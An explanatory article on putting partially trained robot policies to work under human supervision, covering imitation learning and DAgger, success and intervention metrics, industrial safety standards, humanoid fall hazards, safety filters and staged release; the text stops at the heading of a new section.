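# Deploying partially trained robot policies under human monitoring: safety and productivity

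## Unfinished robot policies and why they are put to work

In warehouses across the United States, robots built by the company Ultra pack online orders for paying customers. According to Ultra's account in a post by the model developer Physical Intelligence (2026), when a robot's software has trouble with an order, a remote employee corrects it, and the recording is used to train the next version of the software.

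These robots run on an unfinished policy. A policy is the learned function that turns what a robot senses, such as camera images and joint angles, into its next actions. It is unfinished while it still fails often enough to need human help and its developers are still training it. A supervisor monitors one or more such robots and can take control, on site or remotely. An intervention is a period in which the supervisor controls the robot in place of the policy. Most factory robots, by contrast, weld or paint along paths that engineers program and test beforehand, and nobody expects them to improve on the job.

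Developers use learned policies for tasks that vary too much for a robot to follow a fixed path, such as packing soft parcels or folding laundry. They deploy these policies before training is finished because a policy's own mistakes show most directly what it still has to learn, and it makes them only when it acts. Recordings of real robots are also scarce, and revenue from a half-reliable robot helps pay for more recordings.

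### From demonstrations to a policy

Training usually starts with a person steering the robot's arms by remote control (teleoperation) to do a task, such as folding a towel, again and again while the system records video and the position of every motor. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg compares this work to puppeteering and stresses how much skill and patience it takes. The recordings are divided into pairs of what the robot sensed at one moment and what the person made it do next. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy until its outputs match the person's actions as closely as possible. This is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, behavior cloning, uses only a fixed set of demonstrations.

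Many current systems use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The blog essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* describes the usual design. A vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, processes the images and the instruction. A second network then produces a short snippet of motion, typically by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. This design is attractive because developers can train it on very mixed material, including captioned web images and recordings of people doing tasks, before fine-tuning it on demonstrations of one job.

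Broad training of this sort has so far left many policies unfinished. In September 2026, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, claimed that its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes where they had not trained, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour (Market Business News, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announces a service for fine-tuning the company's models, describes the same routine across very different customers: collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to collect next.

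### Why small errors grow

Supervised learning relies on a model meeting the same kind of data in use as in training. This is often a reasonable assumption for a program that labels photographs, since a wrong label on one photograph does not change the next, but a robot's actions change what its cameras record next. If a policy grips a towel two centimetres from the corner, it makes a crooked fold that no demonstrator produced. The policy has no example to imitate from that state, so its next action is likely to be worse. Researchers call this gap between the states in the demonstrations and the states a policy reaches by itself distribution shift.

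*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) showed the effect in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a policy learned to steer from laps driven by a human on a track floating in space. Training on more of these laps did not reduce the number of falls off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle. The policy trained on its demonstrations would get stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of getting free.

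The paper also gives the damage a formula. Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. Write $\pi^*$ for the expert who gives the demonstrations. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that *the expert* visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

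If $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can reach $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is the most a 100-step run can cost. So this guarantee doesn't rule out complete failure, even for a policy that agrees with the expert 99% of the time.

It is worth seeing how that could happen. An average error of 0.01 over 100 steps is compatible with a policy that always errs at the very first step and would make no other mistake on the expert's path. But the first mistake takes it off that path, and nothing in its training constrains the remaining 99 steps. Real policies will seldom be so unlucky. Ross and colleagues also cite a milder case, due to Kääriäinen, of a program that predicts a sequence one item at a time and uses each output as the input for the next. Its expected number of mistakes is

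$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which comes to about 29 for the same values, where a naive reading of a 1% error rate would lead one to expect a single mistake. The formula fits a chain in which one wrong output spoils all the following ones until a second error happens to cancel it.

### The DAgger loop

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

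1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from those demonstrations.
2. The current policy runs the task, mistakes included. In early rounds the expert may take some of the steps, with a share that shrinks from round to round.
3. For every state visited, the expert supplies the action that would have been right there.
4. These new pairs join all the earlier ones in a single dataset.
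5. A new policy learns from the whole dataset, and the loop returns to step 2.
6. After the last round, the developers keep whichever policy did best on a validation test.

The second step puts an unfinished policy in charge of a machine, and there is no obvious way to avoid this. The states that matter are the ones this particular policy will reach, and the only way to sample them is to run it. Nobody can calculate them in advance, because that would take an accurate model of the robot, the objects and the room.

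In return the guarantee improves. Suppose the policy's error rate is $\epsilon$ over the states that *it* visits. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 1 instead of 100. With $u = 5$, it is at most 5. If one slip can ruin the entire run, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound returns to 100. The growth with $T$ is therefore linear only where an expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps. The theory gives a much weaker guarantee for tasks where a robot might drop and break a glass than for those where a parcel that lands askew can be straightened.

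DAgger's bound also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$, the expert's share of the steps to shrink fast enough, and the training loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The last condition does not hold for the weights of the neural networks in current robots. The $\epsilon$ in the final result is the error of the best single policy on all the states gathered over all the rounds. These states are harder than those in the expert's demonstrations, so a policy that reached 1% error on the demonstrations may not reach it here. For a modern robot, the bound is better used to explain why correction helps than to predict how much it will help.

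The experiments support this. In the kart game, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compared behavior cloning with several methods that learn from interventions, using a simulated robot task of picking up a ring and threading it over a cylinder. Behavior cloning succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts, even with extra demonstrations to match the amount of human correction in the other methods. A method that let the supervisor decide when to take over succeeded in 57, and the paper's own method in 73. SafeDAgger, which also learns from interventions, succeeded in 24. Corrections evidently have to come at useful moments to help more than the same quantity of demonstrations.

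A large enough collection of demonstrations might make it unnecessary to put unfinished policies to work. Russ Tedrake of MIT has seen signs of this. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, he describes an apple-slicing robot that began to show recovery behaviour as his team collected more demonstrations across many tasks. Engineers previously had to program that behaviour by hand. The explanation is plausible because varied demonstrations contain more near-misses than identical repetitions of one task. However, errors still build up in long tasks. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language-action model on jobs such as brewing tea, which take three to five minutes, and found that pure imitation methods lagged furthest behind its own method on those jobs.

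The original DAgger loop needs one more change on a physical robot. Its expert only labels the right action, while the policy stays in control and continues its error. This is harmless in a game that puts the kart back on the track after a fall, but a real arm may break something. Hoque and colleagues add that people find it hard to judge the right action in a state they would never have reached themselves, unless they can take the controls. Practical systems therefore use interventions, as in human-gated DAgger, where the supervisor decides when to step in. This creates a tension between safety and learning, because a supervisor who takes over early protects the goods but also shortens the robot's time in the unfamiliar states that the loop is meant to collect.

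### Useful work as a source of data

The commercial argument starts from the shortage of robot data. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of recordings and had taken somewhat under a year to collect. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset as large as the vision-language one would take another 100,000 years.

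Collection has sped up since, if the sellers' figures are right. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a data supplier, claims to have collected more than 100,000 hours of robot recordings in one year. That is about 11 years of recordings, and at that rate it would still take almost 9,000 years to reach the target. The target is also uncertain, because Goldberg assumes that robots need as much experience as language models need text.

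He sees two cheaper sources of data but considers neither good enough for manipulation. Simulators get friction and contact slightly wrong, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Internet video shows plenty of hands at work, but researchers cannot yet extract precise three-dimensional motion from it. The remaining option is to put robots to work commercially and save the data they record. His examples are Waymo's robot taxis and the parcel sorters of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. He says that Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour, that people help out, and that over four years the company gathered 22 years of data from more than 100 million packages. That is about one part in 4,500 of his target.

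Goldberg's case for early deployment is also narrow. He wants companies to reach commercial reliability by combining learned parts with conventional engineering, such as motion planning and feedback control, whose behaviour engineers can analyse. He does not propose deploying an end-to-end policy on its own and waiting for it to improve. Others would go further in his direction. In *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), a debate published on the same day as his editorial, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT argued that safety-critical uses demand more than learning by trial and error, as MIT CSAIL reports.

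Another blog essay, *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, raises a blunter objection. It argues that useful work tends to require success rates between 97% and 99.9%, and that the easiest way to reach them is to constrain the task until little varies. But a robot on a constrained task rarely meets anything new, so its recordings are of little use for learning other tasks. Progress on the task itself also slows as the policy improves, because failures to learn from drop from one in 10 attempts at 90% success to one in 1,000 at 99.9%. The essay's example is a Xiaomi nut-insertion robot that took about four months to go from 90.2% to 98%. The essay makes an exception for homes, where robots meet new situations daily, though it predicts that on-demand help will be a painful way to gather data even there.

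The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a robot can improve at its current job without becoming more general. The logic of DAgger supports the claim that learning from its mistakes on a job makes a robot better at that job, and the available results agree. Weave Robotics, whose robots fold laundry for businesses in San Francisco, says in the post by Physical Intelligence that adding its data to the model's pretraining halved the interventions per load. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the robot maker AGIBOT, ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks and report an average success rate of 95% after training on the fleet's own attempts and interventions, typically with only a few hours of robot time. Both results are developers' own figures and concern tasks the robots were already doing. The essay doubts that packing boxes brings anyone closer to a general-purpose robot.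 Goldberg's best answer is that Ambi's sorting data helped it add package stacking, but he gives no measurement of the benefit. On present evidence, the prospect of better performance on the same job is a sound reason to deploy an unfinished policy, while any gain in general skill is speculative.

### Laboratory training, assisted work and disguised teleoperation

Three quite different arrangements can look identical on video, with a robot at a table and a person at a screen somewhere.

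In supervised laboratory training, a failed attempt only requires a reset. Researchers choose the task, count every attempt, and can let the policy fail so they can learn what it does. In Hoque and colleagues' physical experiment, for example, a surgical robot threaded a cable around four pegs, and no one depended on the task being completed.

In commercial work with remote help, the policy does most of the task while a customer waits, and a supervisor corrects it before the customer gets the result. Some sellers are open about this. Weave describes its home robot Isaac 0 as a blend of autonomy and teleoperation, according to New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry*. The robot reportedly handles T-shirts and shorts by itself but needs help with trousers and pillowcases, often a correction of five to ten seconds. 1X's home robot NEO also comes with remote experts whom owners can schedule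 for harder chores.

Selling teleoperation as autonomy is deceptive because the seller lets customers or investors believe that a policy produces motion that comes mostly or entirely from a person. New Atlas reports that critics worry companies overstate their robots' independence, and mentions the scrutiny that followed Tesla's demonstrations of its Optimus humanoid in 2024. This is evidence of suspicion about demonstrations, but it does not establish that any company has sold a customer a remote-controlled robot under a false description.

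The distinction also affects what a company learns. A robot under full human control visits only the states that people steer it into, so its recordings are just more demonstrations, which do not show where the policy would have gone wrong.

### Measuring success, autonomy and output

Because a person can rescue an attempt, a success rate means little until one knows whether help was available. Hoque and colleagues separate the two cases. The autonomous success rate is the share of attempts completed without human help. The intervention-aided success rate is the share completed when the robot may receive it. They tested the same trained policies both ways:

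| Task and training method | Success alone | Success with help | Person's share of actions, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring threading, SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 20% |
| Ring threading, LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 12% |
| Ring threading, HG-DAgger | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| Ring threading, ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20% |
| Cable routing, HG-DAgger | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 4% |
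| Cable routing, ThriftyDAgger | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 2% |

The supervisor decides when to take over in HG-DAgger, while in the other three methods the robot requests help according to a rule. The last column is calculated from the average numbers of human and robot actions in successful attempts.

The HG-DAgger policy fails at ring threading more than 40% of the time on its own but did not fail once with a supervisor. Help can also reverse a ranking. The SafeDAgger policy succeeded half as often as the LazyDAgger policy when both ran alone, but with help it succeeded 85% of the time, against 55% for LazyDAgger. An aided score depends on both the policy and whether the person takes over at the right moments. The samples are also small, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

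Companies often use "autonomy" more loosely, to mean the share of working time in which the policy has control. That share can differ greatly from the autonomous success rate. In the cable task, the ThriftyDAgger policy produced about 98% of the actions when help was available, but without help it failed on 3 of 15 attempts. A few well-timed human actions were enough to make up the difference.

Throughput is the number of successfully completed tasks per unit of time. It captures something that both success rates leave out, which is waiting. A robot that stands still for ten minutes until a supervisor is free, and then finishes the job, has a perfect aided record and poor throughput. The cost on the human side needs its own measure, and Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

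$$B = C\,(L + I),$$

where $C$ is the expected number of switches to human control in one attempt, $L$ is the time lost in switching over and back, and $I$ is the expected number of actions the person takes per intervention. If switching is slow, ten short rescues cost much more than one long one.

Companies rarely report their figures in this much detail. In the post by Physical Intelligence, Weave gives its robots' autonomy as a percentage of total time, while Ultra reports a full shift "at 96.4% autonomy" without defining the term. Readers cannot work out from either number how many garments or orders the robots would have completed correctly with nobody on call.

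## Deciding whether the robot may act yet

Success rates and throughput measure how much useful work a robot does, but not what happens to someone who reaches into its workspace at the wrong moment. A developer has to settle that separately, before anything else. The developer first lists the harm the robot could do to people, property and itself in the seconds before anyone can react, then limits that harm by means that would still work if the policy's outputs were nonsense. Once those limits are in place, the developer can ask whether the policy succeeds often enough to justify running it.

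### Task success and physical safety

A success rate usually measures how an attempt ends, so it can miss harm done along the way. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, uses the example of a robot that has to bring a book to a sofa. The robot must reach the sofa and avoid a forbidden region on the way, but a check of the final state verifies only the first requirement. A robot that swung the book past a child's face before reaching the sofa would still count as successful.

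Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the death of Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. Robots there picked parts from shelves, and productivity had risen sharply, but the machinery offered almost no protection to a person in its path. When the inventory system developed a fault, someone asked Williams to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him.

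A robot can also fail at its task without endangering people. According to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, humanoids from Agility Robotics work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. If one dropped every part it picked up, its success rate would be zero, but the people outside the cage would be no less safe.

Poor performance can still raise the danger indirectly, because failures bring people into the robot's space. Williams was doing the work of a broken inventory system. Kenji Urada, who died at a Japanese plant in 1981, had climbed a safety fence to repair a robot arm. In 1984 an American operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. A robot running an unfinished policy drops things and jams more often than a programmed machine, so people have more reasons to step in and tidy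 up.

### Before anyone can react

A useful hazard list starts from what the hardware can do, because nobody can predict every motion that a learned policy might produce. For each item, the developer asks what could happen in the first second or two and what would limit it without any help from the policy. A list for a packing arm, with a last line for a legged robot, might begin like this:

| What could happen | What limits it, whatever the policy does |
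|---|---|
| The arm strikes someone leaning in | A scanner that stops the arm; low speed |
| The gripper crushes a finger | A cap on grip force in the motor controller |
| The arm throws or drops an object | Low speed; a screen; no one below the load |
| The arm pushes over a shelf | Mechanical stops that keep the shelf out of reach |
| The arm hits its own stand or camera | Restricted joint ranges |
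| A legged robot falls on someone | A clear area wider than the robot is tall |

The decision should also account for the load, because the same arm making the same movement can pose different risks with different loads. The introduction to BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of an international robot safety standard, contrasts a small, harmful load such as a hot metal bolt with a large, harmless one such as a box of paper tissues.

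A remote supervisor doesn't appear in the right-hand column, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 m/s. The supervisor takes 1 second to notice a problem and press stop, and the network adds 0.3 seconds. Before the stop command arrives, the arm travels

$$0.5 \times (1 + 0.3) = 0.65 \text{ m}.$$

That distance is most of the reach of many table-mounted arms. Braking at 2 m/s² adds another 0.06 m. If the 0.3-second delay applies separately to the video sent to the supervisor and the command sent back, the arm travels 0.8 m before it starts braking. These distances hold only if the supervisor is watching at that moment, and people cannot keep watching indefinitely. Limiting the travel to 5 cm by human reaction alone would require the arm to move at less than 4 cm/s, which is too slow for most paid work.

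The person in danger may be moving as well. Let $v_h$ be the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed, $t_r$ the time until braking starts, $t_b$ the braking time and $d_b$ the braking distance. The gap between them when the danger first becomes visible must be at least

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + d_b,$$

plus a margin for measurement error. With a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards the arm above, the remote supervisor needs a gap of about 3.2 m. A laser scanner wired to the robot's brakes, with an assumed response time of 0.1 seconds, needs about 0.7 m. A remote supervisor can prevent plenty of spoiled parcels, but cannot be the only protection for anyone within a few steps of the arm.

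### Limits that do not depend on the policy

One test of a protective measure is whether it would still work if the policy's outputs were replaced with random numbers. A mechanical stop at a joint passes, and so does a scanner that halts the robot through its own circuit. A policy's learned tendency to slow down near people fails, however well the policy behaves in trials.

Limiting speed is usually the easiest way to reduce the harm a robot can do, because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. An arm with 5 kg of moving mass carries about 0.6 joules at 0.5 m/s and 2.5 joules at 1 m/s. Brad Porter of Cobot, whose wheeled robots push carts in hospitals, makes a similar argument in the Mint report, saying that his machines move at walking speed and grip too weakly to do much damage. Limits on force address a different injury, because a slow arm can still trap a hand against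 a table and keep pressing.

For factories and warehouses, the main reference is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, which it treats as partly completed machinery. It sets requirements for stops, speed monitoring, and mechanical and software limits on motion. It also requires manufacturers to measure stopping time and distance by a specified method. The new edition sorts robots into Class I and Class II, with different requirements for their safety functions, and adds a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert.

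Part 2 covers the robot as installed, including its gripper, workpieces, task program and surroundings. The integrator must assess the risks, including contact between moving parts and operators, reduce them, and check that the measures work. The standard does not use the term "collaborative robot". BSI explains that only an application can be collaborative, because an arm that is harmless when holding a sponge may be dangerous when holding a knife.

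Part 2 permits several arrangements in which people share a space with the robot. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to a person, and the robot slows or stops before the gap gets too small. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it below thresholds for pain or injury, with separate limits for brief bumps and for clamping. Fences are optional. According to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, a finished cell must be safeguarded, but scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions can do this.

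Part 2 has two further provisions that matter for a robot with a remote supervisor. One covers the reach of each emergency stop, so that people know which machines it will halt. The other is single-point-of-control, which means that while someone controls a robot locally, nobody elsewhere can start it. Without this, a supervisor trying to clear a stalled order could start the arm while a technician's hands are inside the cell. In Urada's accident, the arm started unintentionally while it was in manual mode.

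This scheme does not require the policy to be good, so it suits unfinished policies. It also means the integrator has to assume that the policy may command any motion the limits allow. Nobody can inspect its paths in advance, because it may produce a new one on every attempt and different ones after each update. The protective limits therefore need to be tighter than for a programmed robot doing the same job, or people need to be kept further away.

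ISO 10218 assumes a workplace closed to the public, where the people near the robot are working adults. It does not cover household products or service robots open to the public, so an arm's factory record does not show that a laundry robot using the same arm is safe in a living room.

### Why a humanoid cannot simply lose power

Cutting the power is normally a good last resort for a fixed arm, because brakes clamp the joints and hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting it makes the robot fall.

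Neura Robotics' two-legged 4NE1 weighs 80 kg. If it falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 630 joules, roughly 1,000 times the kinetic energy of a 5 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. It collapsed on its back and kept jerking, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off.

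Agility Robotics had a version of this problem with its humanoid Digit. *Built for the Real World* explains that the company first added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with that controller failed, the robot fell, creating a risk the engineers had not accounted for. Shutting down when a signal is lost is sound practice for a bolted-down machine, but here it caused the hazard. The company then put a safety controller on board, separate from the main computer, so that the controller could step in after a software bug or a bad decision.

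Agility Robotics also added a category 1 stop to its humanoid robot Digit, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* adds that the onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d, which in the standard for machine control systems means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

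A fallback is what the robot does while it is not acting on its policy. For a humanoid, the right one depends on what still works:

- If the policy is confused or the connection drops, but balance control works, the robot can stand still, step away or sit down. Digit 5, Agility's next model, is meant to move aside or wait when it detects someone and to crouch into a sitting position if the person comes very close, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*.
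- If a joint fails, Neura says that the 4NE1 will try to regain its balance and, if it can't, will fold down onto itself instead of toppling.
- If all power goes, only distance helps. Digit 5 is about 1.8 m tall and can reach up to about 2.2 m, and it may be carrying a load of 23 kg, so a clear radius of 2.2 m is a reasonable minimum.

Dexmate, another maker in the Mint report, avoids the question by mounting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the heavy battery. This design makes good sense for a job on a flat warehouse floor. A legged robot's fallbacks need working motors and a working balance controller, which in many humanoids is itself a learned network.

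Existing standards give little help here. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body, found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable at rest. According to BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the driverless truck standard (ISO 3691-4) excludes balancing robots, and the service robot standard (ISO 13482) does not address industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. According to Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3, in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), ISO approved the project in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and publication is planned for about May 2028. ISO listed the standard in 2026 as a committee draft under consultation, and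 TecnoAndroid reported in September 2026 that it was still in committee review, ahead of a vote by 89 member countries. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the group wants to define safety outcomes and leave the technical means to manufacturers.

The draft excludes homes and other non-industrial settings. It also excludes robots whose travel is controlled solely by an operator, though a robot that switches between a policy and a supervisor would presumably remain in scope. Until the standard is published, a factory that wants humanoids next to its staff has no dedicated standard to test them against. Work on performance tests has moved faster. The Russian-language report *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes a newly published international standard for measuring how well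 legged service robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles, but good results on these tests would not show that a humanoid can lose power safely.

### Learned filters and backup policies

A fixed speed cap strict enough for the most dangerous moment slows the robot the rest of the time too, so developers also use software that checks each action as the policy proposes it. A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes only those actions that would lead to danger.

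A common design uses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and reaches zero at the boundary. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -k\,h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $k$ is a positive constant. The nearer the boundary, the more slowly the robot may approach it. For an arm that must stay 0.2 m from a person, $h$ can be the distance minus 0.2 m. With $k = 1$ per second and the person standing still 0.5 m away, $h$ is 0.3, so the filter cuts a requested approach of 0.5 m/s to 0.3 m/s. If the inequality always holds, $h$ shrinks at most exponentially and never reaches zero. That is a real mathematical guarantee, and it applies to any policy, including a terrible one.

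But the filter's protection depends on its assumptions. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the same inequality requires the arm to retreat at 1.3 m/s, which it may be unable to do. If the camera misses the person altogether, the filter has no distance to use and allows full speed. The filter also protects only against dangers that someone has written into $h$, so a distance rule won't prevent a cup of hot water from tipping over.

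Developers use learned filters when they cannot write $h$ by hand, for example to judge whether a stack of boxes is about to topple. A neural network estimates $h$ from data, and the proof applies only to that estimate, so whether the real stack stays up depends on how accurate the network is in that state. The network is subject to the same distribution shift as the policy, so it is likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar states, where the policy is also less reliable.

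A backup controller takes over the task when the policy is predicted to fail. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested this in simulation with two vision-language-action models. The smaller model controlled the arm by default, and a simple network used that model's internal activations to estimate the risk of failure at each step. After the first 20% of the attempt, a high enough risk estimate switched control to the other model, which was about nine times larger.

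The small model alone failed in 646 of 700 attempts. With the larger model as backup, 10.1% of those failures became successes. Switching at random moments, while using the larger model for a similar amount of time, recovered 5.1%, so the warning signal carried information. But even if switching spoiled none of the 54 attempts that the small model would have completed, the pair would succeed only about 17% of the time. Chen also warns that predicting failures accurately does not ensure that they can be prevented, citing a language-model experiment in which interventions triggered by a very accurate predictor reduced success by 26 percentage points.

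The backup in this experiment was built to keep tasks from failing, and the results include no measure of harm. A developer can reasonably use such a system to raise output, but it doesn't justify removing a scanner or a force limit. Neither does a learned filter, because someone still has to establish its reliability through trials.

Safety systems are becoming harder to separate from the policies they guard against. Nvidia sells a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about hazards, and its robotics director, Amit Goel, told Mint that the safety and functional "brains" need to exchange information often. Digit 5 also uses AI to recognise people. Both systems are separate from the task policy, which is valuable, and they may let a robot keep working where a simple scanner would stop it. But a learned person detector would fail the random-numbers test if it relied on the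 policy's features, and even if it didn't, somebody would still have to measure its error rate.

### What trials can prove

Suppose a robot completes 300 attempts without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

If the robot completes 300 attempts without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For any run without failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. A 1% failure rate may be excellent for folding towels, but at 1,000 attempts a day it still means about 10 failures a day.

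Trials alone are far from enough to show that injuries are sufficiently rare. Showing that a robot hurts someone in fewer than one in a million attempts would take about 3 million attempts without an injury, or almost six years of round-the-clock work at one attempt per minute. Testing performance level d in the same way would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers reach such levels by building safety functions from simple parts with known failure rates, often in duplicate, and analysing how the parts fail together. No comparable analysis exists for a large neural network, which is the strongest reason to keep the safety functions outside the policy.

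Small samples also mislead about ordinary failures. Two failures in 120 attempts is a rate of 1.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 5.9%. This can decide whether the work is worth doing at all. Let $s$ be the intervention-aided success rate, $v$ the value of a good order, $c$ the cost of a bad one, $q$ the average number of interventions per order and $w$ the cost of each. The return per order is

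$$sv - (1-s)c - qw.$$

In an invented but plausible example, a good order earns $0.50, replacing a bad one costs $10, and every fifth order needs an intervention that costs $0.10. The robot then earns about $0.30 per order at a failure rate of 1.7%, earns $0.46 at 0.2%, and loses $0.14 at 5.9%. It breaks even at about 4.6%, so 120 attempts do not show whether this robot makes or loses money. Four failures in 240 attempts would give the same observed rate, but the upper limit would be about 4.2%, which is low enough to show that the robot makes money. Injuries should not be included in this calculation, because profit from orders does not compensate a person the robot hits.

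All these figures assume that the trials resemble the job. Three hundred attempts with 10 kinds of parcel are little guide to how the robot will handle an eleventh kind, and attempts made on one morning share the same lighting and camera calibration. A clean run is also weaker evidence if the team restarted the count after earlier failures. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. If the team makes five separate tries at a clean 300 and reports only a successful one, the chance of getting one rises to 22%. The team should fix the number of attempts and the definition of failure before the first attempt.

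### Releasing in stages

Since no affordable trial can establish safety in advance, it makes sense to expose people and goods gradually. No standard prescribes the following stages, and the numbers would vary with the job:

| Stage | Who or what is exposed | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests of the protective limits at full speed and load | The robot | Every stop works, and the longest stopping distance fits within the planned separation |
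| 2. Practice in a closed cell | The robot and test goods | 300 attempts without a serious event |
| 3. Paid work in the closed cell, with a supervisor watching every attempt | Customers' goods | The upper 95% limit on the failure rate, with help, is below break-even |
| 4. Paid work near trained staff, with scanners or force limits | Staff | 3,000 attempts without a serious event, and a safe fallback in each of 60 deliberate disconnections |
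| 5. Less supervision per robot | Staff and goods | The stage 4 criteria hold again under the new staffing |

A serious event is anything that would have injured someone or broken something valuable if a limit had not stopped it, such as a full-speed swing that a scanner cut short. Counting these near misses provides evidence long before anyone gets hurt. The 60 disconnections are only a screen. The fallback could work every time and still have a true failure rate of almost 5%, so the rest of the confidence in it has to come from its design.

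The rules also need conditions for returning the robot to an earlier stage. It should return to stage 1 if a protective limit fails to act or anyone is injured, and to stage 2 after a serious event that the limits contained. When the policy is updated, the stage 1 results remain valid as long as the hardware, tools and layout stay the same, because those results never depended on the policy. The success and near-miss counts apply only to the old version.

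### Whether supervision makes early deployment acceptable

Supporters of early deployment can point out that, with sound limits in place, the policy's mistakes mostly cost money, and the supervisor's corrections help train it. Waiting can also prolong people's exposure to danger. Wei Ding of Noble Machines, which is developing a humanoid for mines and construction sites, argues in the Mint report that a robot working near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery spares a person from being there. Humanoid makers also say they know of no case in which one of their robots has seriously hurt or killed someone.

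That record of no serious injuries is weak evidence of how safe humanoids would be outside cages, because few are at work and some of those are caged. The same report mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China.

The objection to supervision itself is that it fails when it matters most. A remote supervisor reacts at least a second late, and people on site may also fail to rescue someone. When the robot arm pinned Urada, his colleagues were there but did not know that opening the fence would cut the robot's power. Supervision may even make things worse if a company leaves out a scanner because a person is watching the screen.

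Both sides are right about different risks. A supervisor is a good safeguard against mistakes that unfold slowly or can be corrected afterwards, which include most mistakes in packing and folding. The limits on the robot must be adequate against blows, crushing and falls even when nobody is watching. A warehouse arm behind a scanner can meet that condition even with a poor policy. A full-size humanoid cannot currently meet it in a home kitchen, however attentive its remote supervisor is, because there is no cage, no fixed scanners and no room to stay 2.2 m from people.

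## A person watches and takes over

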